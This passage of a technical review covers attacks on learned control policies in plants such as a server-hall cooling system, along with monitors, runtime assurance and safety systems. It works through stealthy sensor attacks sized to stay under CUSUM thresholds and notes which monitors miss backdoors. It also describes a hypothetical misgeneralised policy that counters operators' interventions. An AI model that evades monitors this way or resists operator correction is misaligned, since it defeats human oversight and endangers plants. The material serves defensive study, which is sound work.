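Attackers can also redirect a controller by altering the commands it sends, although feedback makes this harder. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained an attacker to push a simulated robot towards a location the attacker chose. The attacker needed a working copy of the robot's policy and its environment, but not the network's weights. In one set of tests, the robot reached the attacker's target nearly 11 times per episode and its own target about once. After adversarial training, it reached the attacker's target about 6 times and its own nearly 6 times.

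That helps against induced misalignment, but not reliably, as only three of the five robots became resistant. Those three also resisted newly trained attackers. They had learned to give full-strength commands much more often. Lee and colleagues warn that such on-off control wears out physical parts, so in a plant the defence could shorten the life of valves and fans.

In *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated moon lander while an attacker altered its engine commands. They tried two limits on the attacker, one that tended to concentrate the changes on a single command and one that spread them across both. Scores above 2.5 meant a clean landing, and scores below 1 meant the lander had crashed or flown out of view.

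| Study and measure | Under attack, before and after adversarial training | Without an attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, own targets reached per episode | 0.96 → 5.72 | 11.5 → 9.44 |
| Tan and colleagues, average score, concentrated attack | 0.74 → 2.39 | 2.21 → 2.21 |
| Tan and colleagues, average score, spread attack | 0.60 → 2.00 | 2.21 → 1.74 |

Normal performance fell by about a fifth in two of the three cases and not at all in the third. *ARMOR* (2025) describes a drone controller that withstands physical attacks and matches a PID controller when there is no attack. The loss in normal performance therefore depends on the task and on the attacks used in training.

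If the controller cannot tell a false reading from a true one, guarding against false readings unavoidably takes extra energy. Suppose an attacker can make every rack in the server hall appear up to $b$ degrees cooler than it is. To guarantee that the racks stay at 27°C or below, the policy has to keep their readings at or below $27-b$. For $b=2$, that means cooling the hall to 25°C all year, even when there is no attack. For $b=6$, it means 21°C, and the extra cooling would probably use more energy than a learned controller saves. Installing a few protected sensors would be cheaper than overcooling the hall.

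### Attacks that training did not include

Schott and colleagues warn that a controller trained against a fixed adversary can become too specialised in resisting it and remain vulnerable to others. They also describe experiments in which controllers trained against only false observations or only altered actions were still vulnerable to attacks that combined the two, as a covert attack on a plant would.

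Transfer is sometimes better than this suggests. In *Taming the Adversary* (2026), controllers trained against outside forces also coped with changes in a robot's mass that were absent from their training, though how well they coped varied by task. The paper also warns that an adversary without limits can produce disturbances so large that they dominate training.

A supplier who advertises a hardened controller should say what it was tested against. The most demanding test freezes the finished controller and trains a new adversary specifically to defeat it, as *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) does. Testing a controller only against the adversaries it trained with is much less demanding.

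Most of these defences aim to preserve the controller's score, but an attacker may want a specific behaviour. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2026), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, say that to their knowledge theirs is the first defence designed for such attacks. Their work concerns false observations, so it does not conflict with Lee and colleagues' earlier results on altered commands. Yamabe and colleagues also prove that the defence depends on how sensitive the policy is to changes in the state, particularly early on. This fits the cooling policy, which is easy to steer because it responds strongly to a single return-air sensor.

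Adversarial training might remove that proxy by accident. If the adversary falsifies only the return-air reading, while the reward still uses the true rack temperatures, a policy that follows return air will overheat the racks and lose reward, so using the rack readings becomes the better strategy. But if the adversary can falsify the rack readings as well, the policy may learn only to overcool the hall. None of these studies tested whether adversarial training corrects a proxy goal.

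### Retraining the cooling policy

To use regret-based training in the server hall, engineers would have to change the simulator to model each rack's load separately, along with the leaks that let cold air bypass the racks or hot exhaust return to their intakes. A simulator that treats the hall as a single well-mixed volume of air can't produce a hot rack beside a cool one, so no adversary could find a week that reveals the wrong goal. With the changes, the adversary could edit stored weeks by moving work between racks or opening a leak. The engineers would also have to restrict the adversary to physically possible combinations of loads and leaks, and make sure that nobody had tampered with the simulator.

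Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes training can include the levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, once the adversary has identified them. Training would not remove a proxy that depends on something missing from the simulator, such as how a particular sensor drifts with age.

Plants do have one advantage over the key world, which is that they usually have a conventional controller already. Engineers can run it through the same simulated week and use its return in place of the unknown best:

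$$\hat G(\pi;\theta) = V^R(\text{PID};\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

In the invented figures, the PID loops earn 0.9 every week. The policy that tracks return air earns almost 1 in an even week, so its estimated regret is slightly negative and the adversary does not select that week. In an uneven week the policy earns 0.2, and the estimate rises to 0.7. This estimate is too low wherever the PID loops are far from optimal, but it doesn't depend on the policy achieving a good result by luck. No one has published an experiment that uses this estimate on a cooling plant.

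The reward must also be correct in the weeks that the adversary selects. The server hall's formula penalises the hottest rack reading, which matches the designers' intent as long as every rack is in use. But once the operators concentrate the work on fewer racks, the hottest reading might come from an empty rack that is drawing in exhaust. The policy would show high regret whenever it sensibly left that rack alone, and the adversary would fill training with such weeks until the policy learned to waste energy cooling it. Regret-based training favours unusual conditions, where designers are least likely to have checked their formula.

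If training reached the ideal in Theorem 2 with a tolerance of 0.01, and the policy could observe everything relevant, its average loss in the hall would be at most 0.01 instead of 0.48, however often the load was uneven. Current algorithms don't guarantee this, so the engineers would still need to test the trained policy.

The order of training probably also matters. Brown and Young found that early goals persist through later training, which is a reason to include uneven weeks from the start instead of adding them after the policy has learned to target the return air. Lee and colleagues' adversarial training worked only on robots that could already do their task. A sensible plan might therefore be to teach the policy the right goal first and add false readings and commands afterwards, although both findings come from small simulated worlds.

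Doing only the second part could be worse than doing neither. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite the concern that making a system's skills more robust without correcting its goal can worsen the outcome. Suppose engineers train the policy that tracks return air to withstand altered fan commands. The policy already tends to undo people's help, as with the portable cooling unit, and this training would make it better at doing so. If an operator forced the fans to run faster to cool the racks, the policy would counter the change as it had learned to counter tampering, by raising the supply-air temperature as far as its 25°C cap allows.

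## Whether monitoring can notice in time

Some wrong goals will survive training, so engineers may also want to monitor the controller while it runs and take it out of the control loop if something looks wrong. A monitor helps only if it detects the problem before the damage is done and its alarms are right often enough that operators keep responding. The problems it can detect depend on whether it compares the controller's readings with the training data, with the physics of the plant, or with what the designers wanted.

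### What each kind of monitor can see

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs checks whether the controller's readings resemble those in its training data. This matters because neural networks tend to do well on such data and worse on other data, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) explains. In the server hall, the monitor could learn that the return air is usually about 10 degrees warmer than the hottest rack. If that gap had a standard deviation of half a degree in training, a gap of 4 degrees is 12 standard deviations from normal, and the monitor can raise an alarm before any rack is too hot. A cruder monitor that checked each sensor against its usual range might not raise an alarm until a rack had overheated.

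However, the alarm responds to unfamiliar conditions whether or not they are harmful, so it would also go off if the policy had learned the right goal and was keeping every rack cool. It can also miss harmful changes. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), which deals with attacks on computer networks, points out that a model's decisions can become wrong while the data look the same as before. If the hall's owners installed more delicate servers and lowered the limit from 27°C to 25°C, every reading would stay familiar while the policy kept the racks too warm.

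A physical-consistency monitor predicts each reading from a model of the plant and examines the residual, which is the difference between the actual and predicted readings. A drifting sensor, a stuck valve or a forged reading can all produce a residual, but a misgeneralising controller that receives true readings does not. If the policy cuts the cooling and the hottest rack warms to 33°C, a model that takes the policy's commands into account also predicts 33°C, so the residual is zero. A poor model that assumed a fixed temperature gap between the racks and the return air would produce a residual here, but it would also produce one for a policy with the right goal.

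An outcome monitor checks whether the plant is achieving what its designers want. The simplest version is a limit on the hottest rack's temperature. A fuller version could recalculate the designers' reward from live readings and compare it with the reward the PID loops would normally get. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot monitor, Sentinel, that checks separately for erratic behaviour and for consistent behaviour that makes no progress on the task. The cooling policy steadily holds the return air at 37°C, so it would pass a check for erratic behaviour, and only a check on the racks themselves would reveal the fault.

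| Monitor | Natural shift with a wrong goal | Falsified sensor | Triggered backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | Can alarm early if it compares sensors with one another | Alarms unless the false readings resemble the training data | Alarms only if the trigger looks unusual |
| Physical consistency | No alarm, because true readings fit the physics | Alarms unless the attacker keeps the residuals small | No alarm, because the plant responds normally to harmful commands |
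| Outcomes | Alarms once a rack is too hot | Alarms only if the sensors it relies on are still accurate | Alarms once the harm is measurable |

The entries for backdoors are inferences from how the monitors work, not test results. They may overstate the input monitor's ability to detect backdoors, because if engineers fit it to training data that an attacker has poisoned, the trigger will resemble that data.

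In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues add a case in which an attacker takes over the controller so that its commands no longer follow from its readings. A plant could look for this by running a second copy of the policy on another computer and comparing the commands. The comparison would not reveal a backdoor in the policy, because the copy would contain it too.

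### Adding up small residuals

Some residual is always present, since sensors are noisy and models are imperfect. The simplest test raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds a threshold, so it misses a smaller error however long the error lasts. The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

$$S_k = \max\left(0,\; S_{k-1} + |r_k| - d\right), \qquad \text{alarm when } S_k > h$$

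Here $r_k$ is the residual at sample $k$, $d$ is an allowance for ordinary error, and the total starts at zero. Engineers set $d$ a little above the usual size of the residual, so the total keeps falling back to zero in normal operation.

With an allowance of $d = 0.3$ and a threshold of $h = 3$, both in degrees, a residual that stays at 0.8 adds 0.5 to the total at each sample. The total reaches the threshold after six samples and exceeds it after seven. With a sample every five minutes, the alarm comes after 35 minutes. A residual that stays at 0.25 never raises an alarm, because it is smaller than the allowance and the total stays at zero. A single bad reading with a residual of 2 adds 1.7 to the total, which then falls back to zero over the next few samples.

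Urbina and colleagues tried both kinds of test on a room-sized water-treatment plant. One stage of the plant keeps the water's pH close to 7 by switching an acid pump on and off. When they falsified the pH sensor so that the pump kept running, both tests raised an alarm. When they then altered the pump so that it kept running despite commands to switch off but reported that it had switched off, only the CUSUM detector raised an alarm.

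### Attacks shaped to the threshold

Urbina and colleagues did not tailor either of these attacks to the detector's threshold. They next assumed an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and who always keeps the total at or below $h$. By definition, such an attack is never detected, so the detection rate cannot be used to compare detectors. They instead measured how far an undetected attacker could push the plant in a given time, and weighed this against the average time between false alarms.

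The same approach works on the server hall's return-air sensor. Suppose the monitor predicts each reading by adding the expected change to the previous one. An attacker can report 0.3 degrees less than predicted at every sample. The total never rises, but each new prediction starts from a false reading, so the error grows. After 20 samples, or 100 minutes, the sensor reads six degrees low, enough for the policy to let the hottest rack reach 33°C.

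A more aggressive attacker would use up the whole threshold at once, with a first step of 3.3 degrees followed by steps of 0.3, and get there in 50 minutes. Unlike the patient attacker, this one must know the exact value of the running total just before the attack begins. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) points out this requirement and treats it as an advantage of CUSUM over tests with no memory.

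The patient attack would be harder if the monitor predicted the return-air temperature from sensors the attacker couldn't reach. The false readings would then not affect its predictions, and a lasting error could be no larger than 0.3 degrees. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) proposes also testing the residuals for randomness. Ordinary residuals scatter randomly above and below zero, so this test stops the attacker from holding the error on one side. The outcome monitor also helps, because the true rack readings would pass the 29°C limit once the error exceeded two degrees.

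In the water plant, water with a pH below 5 damages the filters and pipes. The best model delayed an undetected attacker from pushing the pH that low by more than five minutes, compared with less than three minutes for a linear model. In another stage, the attacker tried to make a tank overflow by reporting that the water was rising more slowly than it was. CUSUM could prevent a spill with a false alarm about every 170 minutes. A test without memory could prevent one only with a very low threshold, which caused many more false alarms.

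Urbina and colleagues consider one false alarm every 170 minutes tolerable, but that is more than eight a day from one tank. The estimate is also rough, since it comes from an eight-hour run that would have contained only about three false alarms.

Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied the problem on the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant on which Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested their adaptive controller. In one simulated attack, falsified readings caused the reactor's pressure to pass 3,000 kPa, at which the reactor could explode, after about two hours.

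The detectors monitored five critical measurements, including the reactor's pressure and temperature. Each detector predicted its measurement from 36 other sensors and nine control signals, and raised an alarm if the reading differed too much from the prediction. This makes an attack harder, because changing one reading can make another look wrong. The attacker knew everything about the system but could alter only a limited number of sensors. The attacker's goal was to lower a critical reading as far as possible without setting off any detector, so that the plant's controllers would push the true value up.

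Finding the best attack is computationally hard in general, but approximate methods found very effective ones. Neural-network detectors predicted normal readings more accurately than linear ones but tended to let attackers do more damage, often much more. Averaging the two kinds of prediction did not solve this. An engineer who chose a detector by its accuracy on normal data could therefore choose the one that allows more damage.

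Ghafouri and colleagues then adjusted the thresholds of the linear detectors. They lowered thresholds where an undetected attack could do the most harm and raised them where it could do the least, to keep the total number of false alarms about the same. This greatly reduced the effect of the worst attack. Before the adjustment, the detectors together produced about one false alarm an hour, which is a lot for a control room to investigate.

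### How quickly monitors notice a shift

Natural shifts can't adapt to a monitor as attackers can, but they may still be hard to detect. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on a learned policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. They fitted each detector to 30 normal flights. For each of nine faults, they ran 20 flights in which the fault began at step 166 of 500. Their main score is the chance that a detector rates a faulty moment as more suspicious than a normal moment from the same part of a flight. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

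| Fault | Score of the best detector | That detector's average delay, out of 334 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings shuffled in time, so that they no longer match one another | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Engine stuck on one command | 0.919 | 45 |
| Craft responds differently to all commands | 0.927 | 297 |
| Response drifts gradually | 0.869 | 326 |
| Readings arrive late | 0.697 | 323 |
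| Only the main engine's effect changes | 0.636 | 334 |

The long delays come mostly from one detector, which compares each new state with the predictions of several learned models. It had the best average score of the eight, but its alarm threshold was the highest value it had produced on normal data held back for testing. It could therefore score abnormal moments higher than normal ones and still rarely raise an alarm. A faster detector, based on simple statistics over a moving window, scored 0.899 when the craft responded differently to all commands and raised an alarm after 27 steps on average. Comparing monitors by accuracy alone would miss this difference in delay.

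CUSUM, which had seemed well suited to gradual drift, averaged 0.495 across the nine faults, no better than guessing. Its success depends on the signal it adds up. Another detector scored about 0.90, but only 0.54 when Mittag and colleagues compared faulty and normal moments from the same part of a flight. Its output had risen towards the end of every flight, including the normal ones. A plant could make the same mistake by testing a monitor on normal data from spring and faulty data from summer.

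*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes shifts that alter what a controller observes from shifts that alter how its environment responds. Except when readings arrived late, the lander's detectors detected the first kind much more easily than the second. This is partly encouraging for the server hall, where the return-air and rack temperatures stop moving together. But shuffling a lander's readings is a far cruder change than narrowing a temperature gap, and all the results come from one policy in one simulated task.

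Simple detectors can perform as well as more elaborate ones, or better. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used only an average over each episode and a measure of similarity to the training data, and it matched or beat other detectors on standard tests with about 600 times less computing. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a more complicated method, which compares how likely each change of state is forwards and backwards in time. The comparison gave no advantage, and a version that used only the forward likelihood did better on one measure of accuracy and raised alarms sooner.

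### An agent that asks for help

A controller might also signal its own uncertainty and ask someone to take over. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, the game in which agents learn to run to the end of a level and ignore coins elsewhere. One agent trained in the usual way, with the coin always at the far right. A second agent trained with the coin in random places and served as the expert. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose its next action. The researchers ran each method of deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels and compared the methods at equal rates of asking, because help takes up a supervisor's time.

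In five versions, the agent asked for help when its choice of action looked uncertain, for example when even its preferred action had an unusually low probability. All five collected more coins than an agent without help, even when requests were rare. But the agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when the coin came into view, although the coin's position was the important difference from training.

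Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector for the same task. Its input was either the game image or the first agent's internal representation of that image. Both versions did better than the five methods based on uncertainty, but the image version did so only barely, possibly because the coin takes up very few pixels.

Asking an expert for help at random times did significantly better than asking when the agent was uncertain, and about as well as using the anomaly detectors. Random requests probably helped because many came early in a level, before the agent had passed the coin. The improvement over no help therefore shows that an expert is useful, but not that the agent could detect when it needed one.

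To find out how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two more systems to choose when the expert should act. They trained both on the test levels themselves, which would be impossible for conditions nobody had foreseen, and both did far better than every other method. The one that received the game image called on the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the first agent's internal representation. It called on the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one, often near ledges, where many of the coins were. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the first agent's network did not represent the coin at all. If so, no monitor that relied on that network's internal state could have detected that the coin had moved.

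The cooling policy could have the same blind spot. Return air at 37°C is the state it learned to reach in training, so its uncertainty about the next command could stay low. Random checks would be more useful. A technician with a 1-in-50 chance of inspecting the hall in any given hour would find a lasting fault after about 50 hours on average, which is too slow for an overheating rack but quick enough for gradual wear.

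Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, have since turned the problem into a benchmark with a range of environments. The agent has no contact with experts during training, but during testing it has to cope with both new conditions and expert intervention. This setup resembles a plant whose operators played no part in training the controller.

### Drift, fault or attack

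An alarm does not identify its cause. If the return-air reading suddenly drops by six degrees, the sensor may have failed, an attacker may be falsifying the reading, or somebody may have recalibrated the sensor, as happened in Luo and colleagues' chiller plants. All three can produce the same residual. The cause matters because a technician can replace a faulty sensor, but an attacker who can change one reading may be able to change others.

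*Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis* (2026) argues that detecting an anomaly and finding its cause require different techniques. It proposes combining physical measurements with records of what the control software did. The method traces data through the software to check whether it passes from a variable that holds a measurement to one that controls equipment. In the server hall, a maintenance record would point to recalibration, while an unexplained change in the program that handles the reading would point to tampering. An attacker with enough access might alter the records too, so they are best kept on a separate system.

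Slow changes are harder to explain. A thermometer that drifts with age and an attacker who adds a small error every day could produce much the same readings for months. Checking against a second thermometer would reveal the error in both cases, but not its cause.

### Why most alarms may be false

Real events are rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that a wrong goal or an attack affects one hour in 1,000. The monitor detects 99% of these events and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal hours. Over 1,000 hours, it gives about one real alarm and ten false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

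$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.99}{0.001 \times 0.99 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.09$$

or about 9%. One event in 1,000 hours is also a pessimistic assumption, since it means one roughly every six weeks. If there were one a year, only about 1% of alarms would be real.

Reducing false alarms would increase the share of alarms that are real much more than improving detection would, because the monitor already catches nearly every event. If it raised false alarms in 0.1% of normal hours, about half of its alarms in the original example would be real.

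Urbina and colleagues recommend stating the average time between false alarms, because a percentage can be misleading. At a false-alarm rate of 1% an hour, a single monitor gives a false alarm about every four days, and a plant with 100 such monitors would have about one an hour. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* warns that false alarms can cause unnecessary shutdowns or teach operators to disregard alerts.

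Engineers could respond only when two monitors both raise an alarm. If the monitors' errors were independent, they would both give a false alarm in only one normal hour in 10,000, and about 91% of joint alarms would be real. But this would suppress warnings that only one kind of monitor can give. A physical-consistency monitor would never flag the cooling policy's wrong goal, because there would be no residual. It would make more sense to respond to a single clear sign of harm, such as a hot rack, and to investigate unfamiliar readings.

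### Separating correlated signals before installation

Rather than wait for an alarm, engineers can test a controller for a wrong goal before they install it by creating conditions in which signals that normally change together change independently.

In the Atari game Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a slight delay, so the heights of the paddle and ball have a correlation of more than 99%. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents could learn to follow this paddle instead of the ball. They discovered this by converting an agent's policy into a readable decision tree, which compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball.

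To confirm the finding, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The readable agents and ordinary neural-network agents both fell to about the level of random play. This was surprising for the neural networks because importance maps, a common way to show which parts of an image influence a network, had highlighted the ball as well as both paddles. The maps didn't show how the networks used those parts of the image. The researchers then removed the opponent from the readable agent's input, and the agent learned to play well whether or not the opponent was visible.

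The server hall's engineers could use the same remedy and remove the return-air reading from the policy's inputs. This would take less work than most changes to its training, but they would lose a backup for the rack sensors, and they would first have to know that the return-air reading was the problem.

However, hiding a signal is a poor test for goal misgeneralisation. An agent that plays at random once its opponent disappears shows a capability failure, because it has lost its only guide. To find out whether a policy competently pursues a proxy, testers should move the suspect signal and see whether the policy follows. The CoinRun test did this by moving the coin, and a test in the server hall could do it by adding 3 degrees to the return-air reading.

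A low score can also just mean that a test is too hard. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by making games easier, for example by stopping all the cars in a game about crossing a busy road. About 130 people each had a short time to learn one of 15 games and were then tested on a changed version. Average human scores improved in 13 of the games. The trained agents mostly did much worse, and even the algorithm least affected by the changes lost more than half its score in ten of the games.

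An equally easy test for the server hall would put a light total load on only four racks. The plant would have far more cooling capacity than it needed, so difficult conditions could not explain a hot rack.

A bad result in this test could still come from a wrong goal or a breakdown. Abdel Sadek and colleagues separated the two by also scoring their agents on the proxy goal, which they had never used in training. Engineers could do the same by applying both of the server hall's formulas to the same simulated week. A low score on the designers' reward and a high score on the return-air version would indicate a wrong goal, while low scores on both would suggest a breakdown.

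To test whether a controller has learned a proxy, engineers first need to know which signals to suspect. They could list every pair of signals that are very closely correlated in the training data. A data hall with 40 rack sensors and one return-air sensor has only 820 pairs of temperatures, so engineers could use a simulator to make each pair diverge in turn. They could start with the signals that most closely follow the hottest rack's temperature, since the reward depends on it. The list would miss a proxy that combined several signals.

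### Looking inside the policy

Delfosse and colleagues found a previously unknown proxy, but they could read the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* describes a similar case, in which inspecting a decision tree showed that it had learned only a single grid-world layout. A revised policy solved random layouts and was still readable.

Ordinary networks are harder to monitor. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent with 3.5 million parameters from the experiments of Langosco and colleagues. The agent had trained in mazes with cheese only in or near the upper right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the paths divided, predicted its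 choice with 82% accuracy. The agent seemed to have both goals, and which one it pursued depended partly on the maze.

Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the cheese. Each channel is a grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. When the researchers replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the dividing point changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. They could often send the agent to a chosen location by changing one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage. An attacker who could write to a running network might be able to do the same.

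The cheese channels in the maze agent's network represented the intended goal, not the proxy, and the proxy was already known from the agent's behaviour. Someone who found these channels without running the agent in new mazes might wrongly conclude that it would always go to the cheese. The CoinRun agent's network, by contrast, apparently did not represent the coin. So when an agent pursues a proxy, its network may or may not contain the information needed to pursue the intended goal.

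In the server hall, engineers who found a part of the network that calculated the hottest rack's temperature would therefore still not know whether the policy uses it. They could check by changing that value inside the network and watching the policy's commands. If the commands for supply air and airflow stayed the same, the policy would not be using the temperature.

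## Whether independent safety systems and human approval contain the harm

Engineers can limit what a policy does even if they never find out what goal it is pursuing. Suppose a separate device cuts the power to any rack in the server hall that reaches 32°C. The device works the same way whether the policy learned the wrong goal, an attacker falsified the return-air reading or a fan seized up. The argument for containment is that, if it works, nobody has to interpret the network or foresee the attack first.

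### Safety instrumented systems

Process plants have relied on safety instrumented systems for decades. Such a system has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and it brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Engineers call this a trip. The simulated reactor in the Tennessee Eastman process could explode at 3,000 kPa, so a trip might close the feed valves at 2,900 kPa.

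Under IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industries, designers should keep them separate from ordinary control so that no single fault can both push the plant towards danger and disable its protection. Control and safety may share a sensor only if an analysis shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. In the attack that Ghafouri and colleagues simulated on this reactor, a trip that used the falsified pressure sensor could have failed to activate, but one with its own sensor that the attacker couldn't reach would have stopped the reactor at 2,900 kPa.

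The standard grades each safety function by how likely it is to fail when the plant needs it. At safety integrity level 2, that probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Let $p$ be the probability and $d$ the number of times a year that the plant needs the trip. If the trip is the only protection, then

$$\text{accidents per year} \approx d \times p$$

With $p = 0.005$ and one demand every ten years, the plant would have an accident about once in 2,000 years.

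The controller affects the demand rate $d$. Suppose a learned controller with a wrong goal pushes the reactor to its limit every month. A trip system that is tested once a year and has $p = 0.005$ fails silently about once in 100 years, and with monthly demands nearly every silent failure would lead to an accident. The accident rate is therefore about 20 times what the designers calculated, although nobody has touched the safety system. Multiplying 12 demands a year by 0.005 gives an accident every 17 years, which is too pessimistic because it assumes that a failed trip system goes unnoticed until its yearly test, whereas the accident at the next demand would reveal it. Even perfect separation therefore only reduces how much the controller's goal matters, by a factor that engineers can estimate if they count how often the plant trips.

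### Switching while the fallback can still recover

A trip usually stops production, whereas run-time assurance keeps the plant running under a different controller. The best-known version is the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has an advanced controller that has not been fully verified, a simple fallback controller that has, and a monitor that selects which one controls the plant. The server hall's switch at 29°C is a Simplex design.

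Everything depends on when the monitor switches. Let $S$ be the set of safe plant states, and let $R$ be the smaller set of states from which the fallback controller would keep the plant in $S$ from then on, whatever disturbances from an agreed set $D$ occur. With $f$ again the plant's dynamics, the monitor lets the learned controller's action $u$ go ahead in state $x$ only if

$$f(x,u,d) \in R \quad \text{for every } d \in D$$

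and otherwise hands control to the fallback. If the plant starts in $R$, it never leaves $S$. Either the learned action leads to another state in $R$, or the fallback takes over from a state that it can handle by definition. The argument doesn't mention the learned controller's goal or its training, and it would hold for a controller that was actively trying to wreck the plant.

It does assume that the monitor knows the true state, that $f$ is accurate and that nothing outside $D$ happens. A monitor that waits until the plant is about to leave $S$ has waited too long. In the server hall, the latest safe switching temperature is roughly

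$$T_{\text{switch}} = T_{\text{damage}} - v\,(\tau_{\text{check}} + \tau_{\text{fallback}})$$

where $v$ is how fast a rack heats up, $\tau_{\text{check}}$ the time between checks and $\tau_{\text{fallback}}$ the time the fallback needs to stop the rise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that damage begins at 32°C, a badly cooled rack warms by half a degree a minute, the monitor checks every minute and the fallback needs five minutes. The switch must then come at $32 - 0.5 \times 6 = 29$°C, exactly where the engineers put it. If the monitor checked only every five minutes, as often as the policy acts, it would have to switch at 27°C. That is the top of the normal range, so the fallback would be in charge much of the time.

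If the operators concentrate the computing work on a few racks, the same change that exposes the policy's wrong goal, those racks give off more heat and might warm by a full degree a minute. The highest safe switching temperature then falls to 26°C, and the 29°C switch no longer protects them. A shift can shrink $R$ and also make the controller go wrong, so engineers should recalculate the threshold whenever they change how the hall is used.

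Temperature may also be the wrong thing to check. Suppose the fallback relies on a tank of chilled water in emergencies, and the policy has learned to save electricity by keeping that tank nearly empty. Every rack reads 26°C, yet the plant has already left $R$ because the fallback has almost no chilled water to use. The monitor would need to check the tank level too. This is easy to overlook because the screen seldom shows what a fallback requires until someone uses it.

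### A shield trained on attacks

Shielding is closely related to the Simplex design. A shield examines each action and replaces the unsafe ones, often for a single step, instead of handing the plant to a backup controller for a long period. Engineers can prove that a shield works when they have an accurate model of a small system. The proof is harder for larger systems, and Xiong, Zhu and colleagues tried to do without a model by learning the shield from examples in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020).

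One study covered 20 trained controllers for simulated robots, vehicles and aircraft. The researchers first searched for small changes to the system's position or motion, like those a bump in the ground might cause, that would make the controller fail. They used the results to train a detector that sorts states into safe and unsafe. Then they trained a second policy to take over whenever the detector classified a state as unsafe. This policy's reward came partly from the detector and partly from a direct measure of safety, such as how far a robot's body was above the height that counts as a fall.

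The table covers four of their controllers. The first two columns of figures show how often a nudge led to a failure without the shield. The third shows the share of attacks on the original controller that the shield defeated, and the last shows how many fewer unsafe states a new search found with the shield in place.

| Simulated system | Failures, random nudges | Failures, searched nudges | Attacks defeated | Reduction in a fresh search |
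|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter | 0.00% | 0.26% | 100% | 100% |
| F-16 fighter | 0.01% | 2.60% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Four-legged robot (the least successful of its five controllers) | 0.17% | 1.26% | 82.6% | 66.2% |
| Humanoid robot | 0.38% | 2.00% | 91.9% | 22.9% |

Across all 20 controllers, the shield defeated between 82.6% and 100% of the attacks, and the return changed by under 6% on average. For the humanoid robot, the shield stopped about nine in ten of the attacks devised without it, but an attacker who searched again with the shield in place found only 23% fewer unsafe states. Testing the shield only against the original attacks would therefore greatly overstate its strength.

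Xiong and colleagues give three reasons for not guaranteeing safety. Some of the nudged states lie outside $R$, as defined above. For example, a robot that is already toppling will fall whatever its controller does. Their detector has learned only from attacks that their search found, and they can't be sure that a fallback trained by reinforcement learning will always be reliable.

The results don't cover an attacker who falsifies a plant's readings, because the nudges changed the system's true state and the detector saw that state accurately. The fallback is itself a learned policy, rewarded in part for reaching states that the detector classifies as safe. If the detector wrongly classifies a region as safe, the fallback has been trained to go there. It could also misgeneralise in the same way as the controller it is meant to correct. A plain PID loop that engineers have run for years would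 be less capable but better understood. The more recent wind-farm simulation by Quick and colleagues also supports using simple limits, as long as they rely on measurements that the attacker can't falsify.

### When the safety system is the target

In 2017 attackers loaded the malware now called TRITON, or Trisis, onto the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers, Schneider Electric Triconex models, have a physical key that can block reprogramming, but someone had left the key in the position that allows reprogramming. The malware could have let the attackers change the safety logic, but the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led investigators to the intrusion.

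The safety system worked in the end, though partly through luck. It had its own logic and its own shutdown, which made it separate enough for random faults, but an attacker could still reach it over a network. The calculation with $d$ and $p$ also fails here, because it treats the trip's failure and the plant's need for it as unrelated, and an attacker can cause both at the same time.

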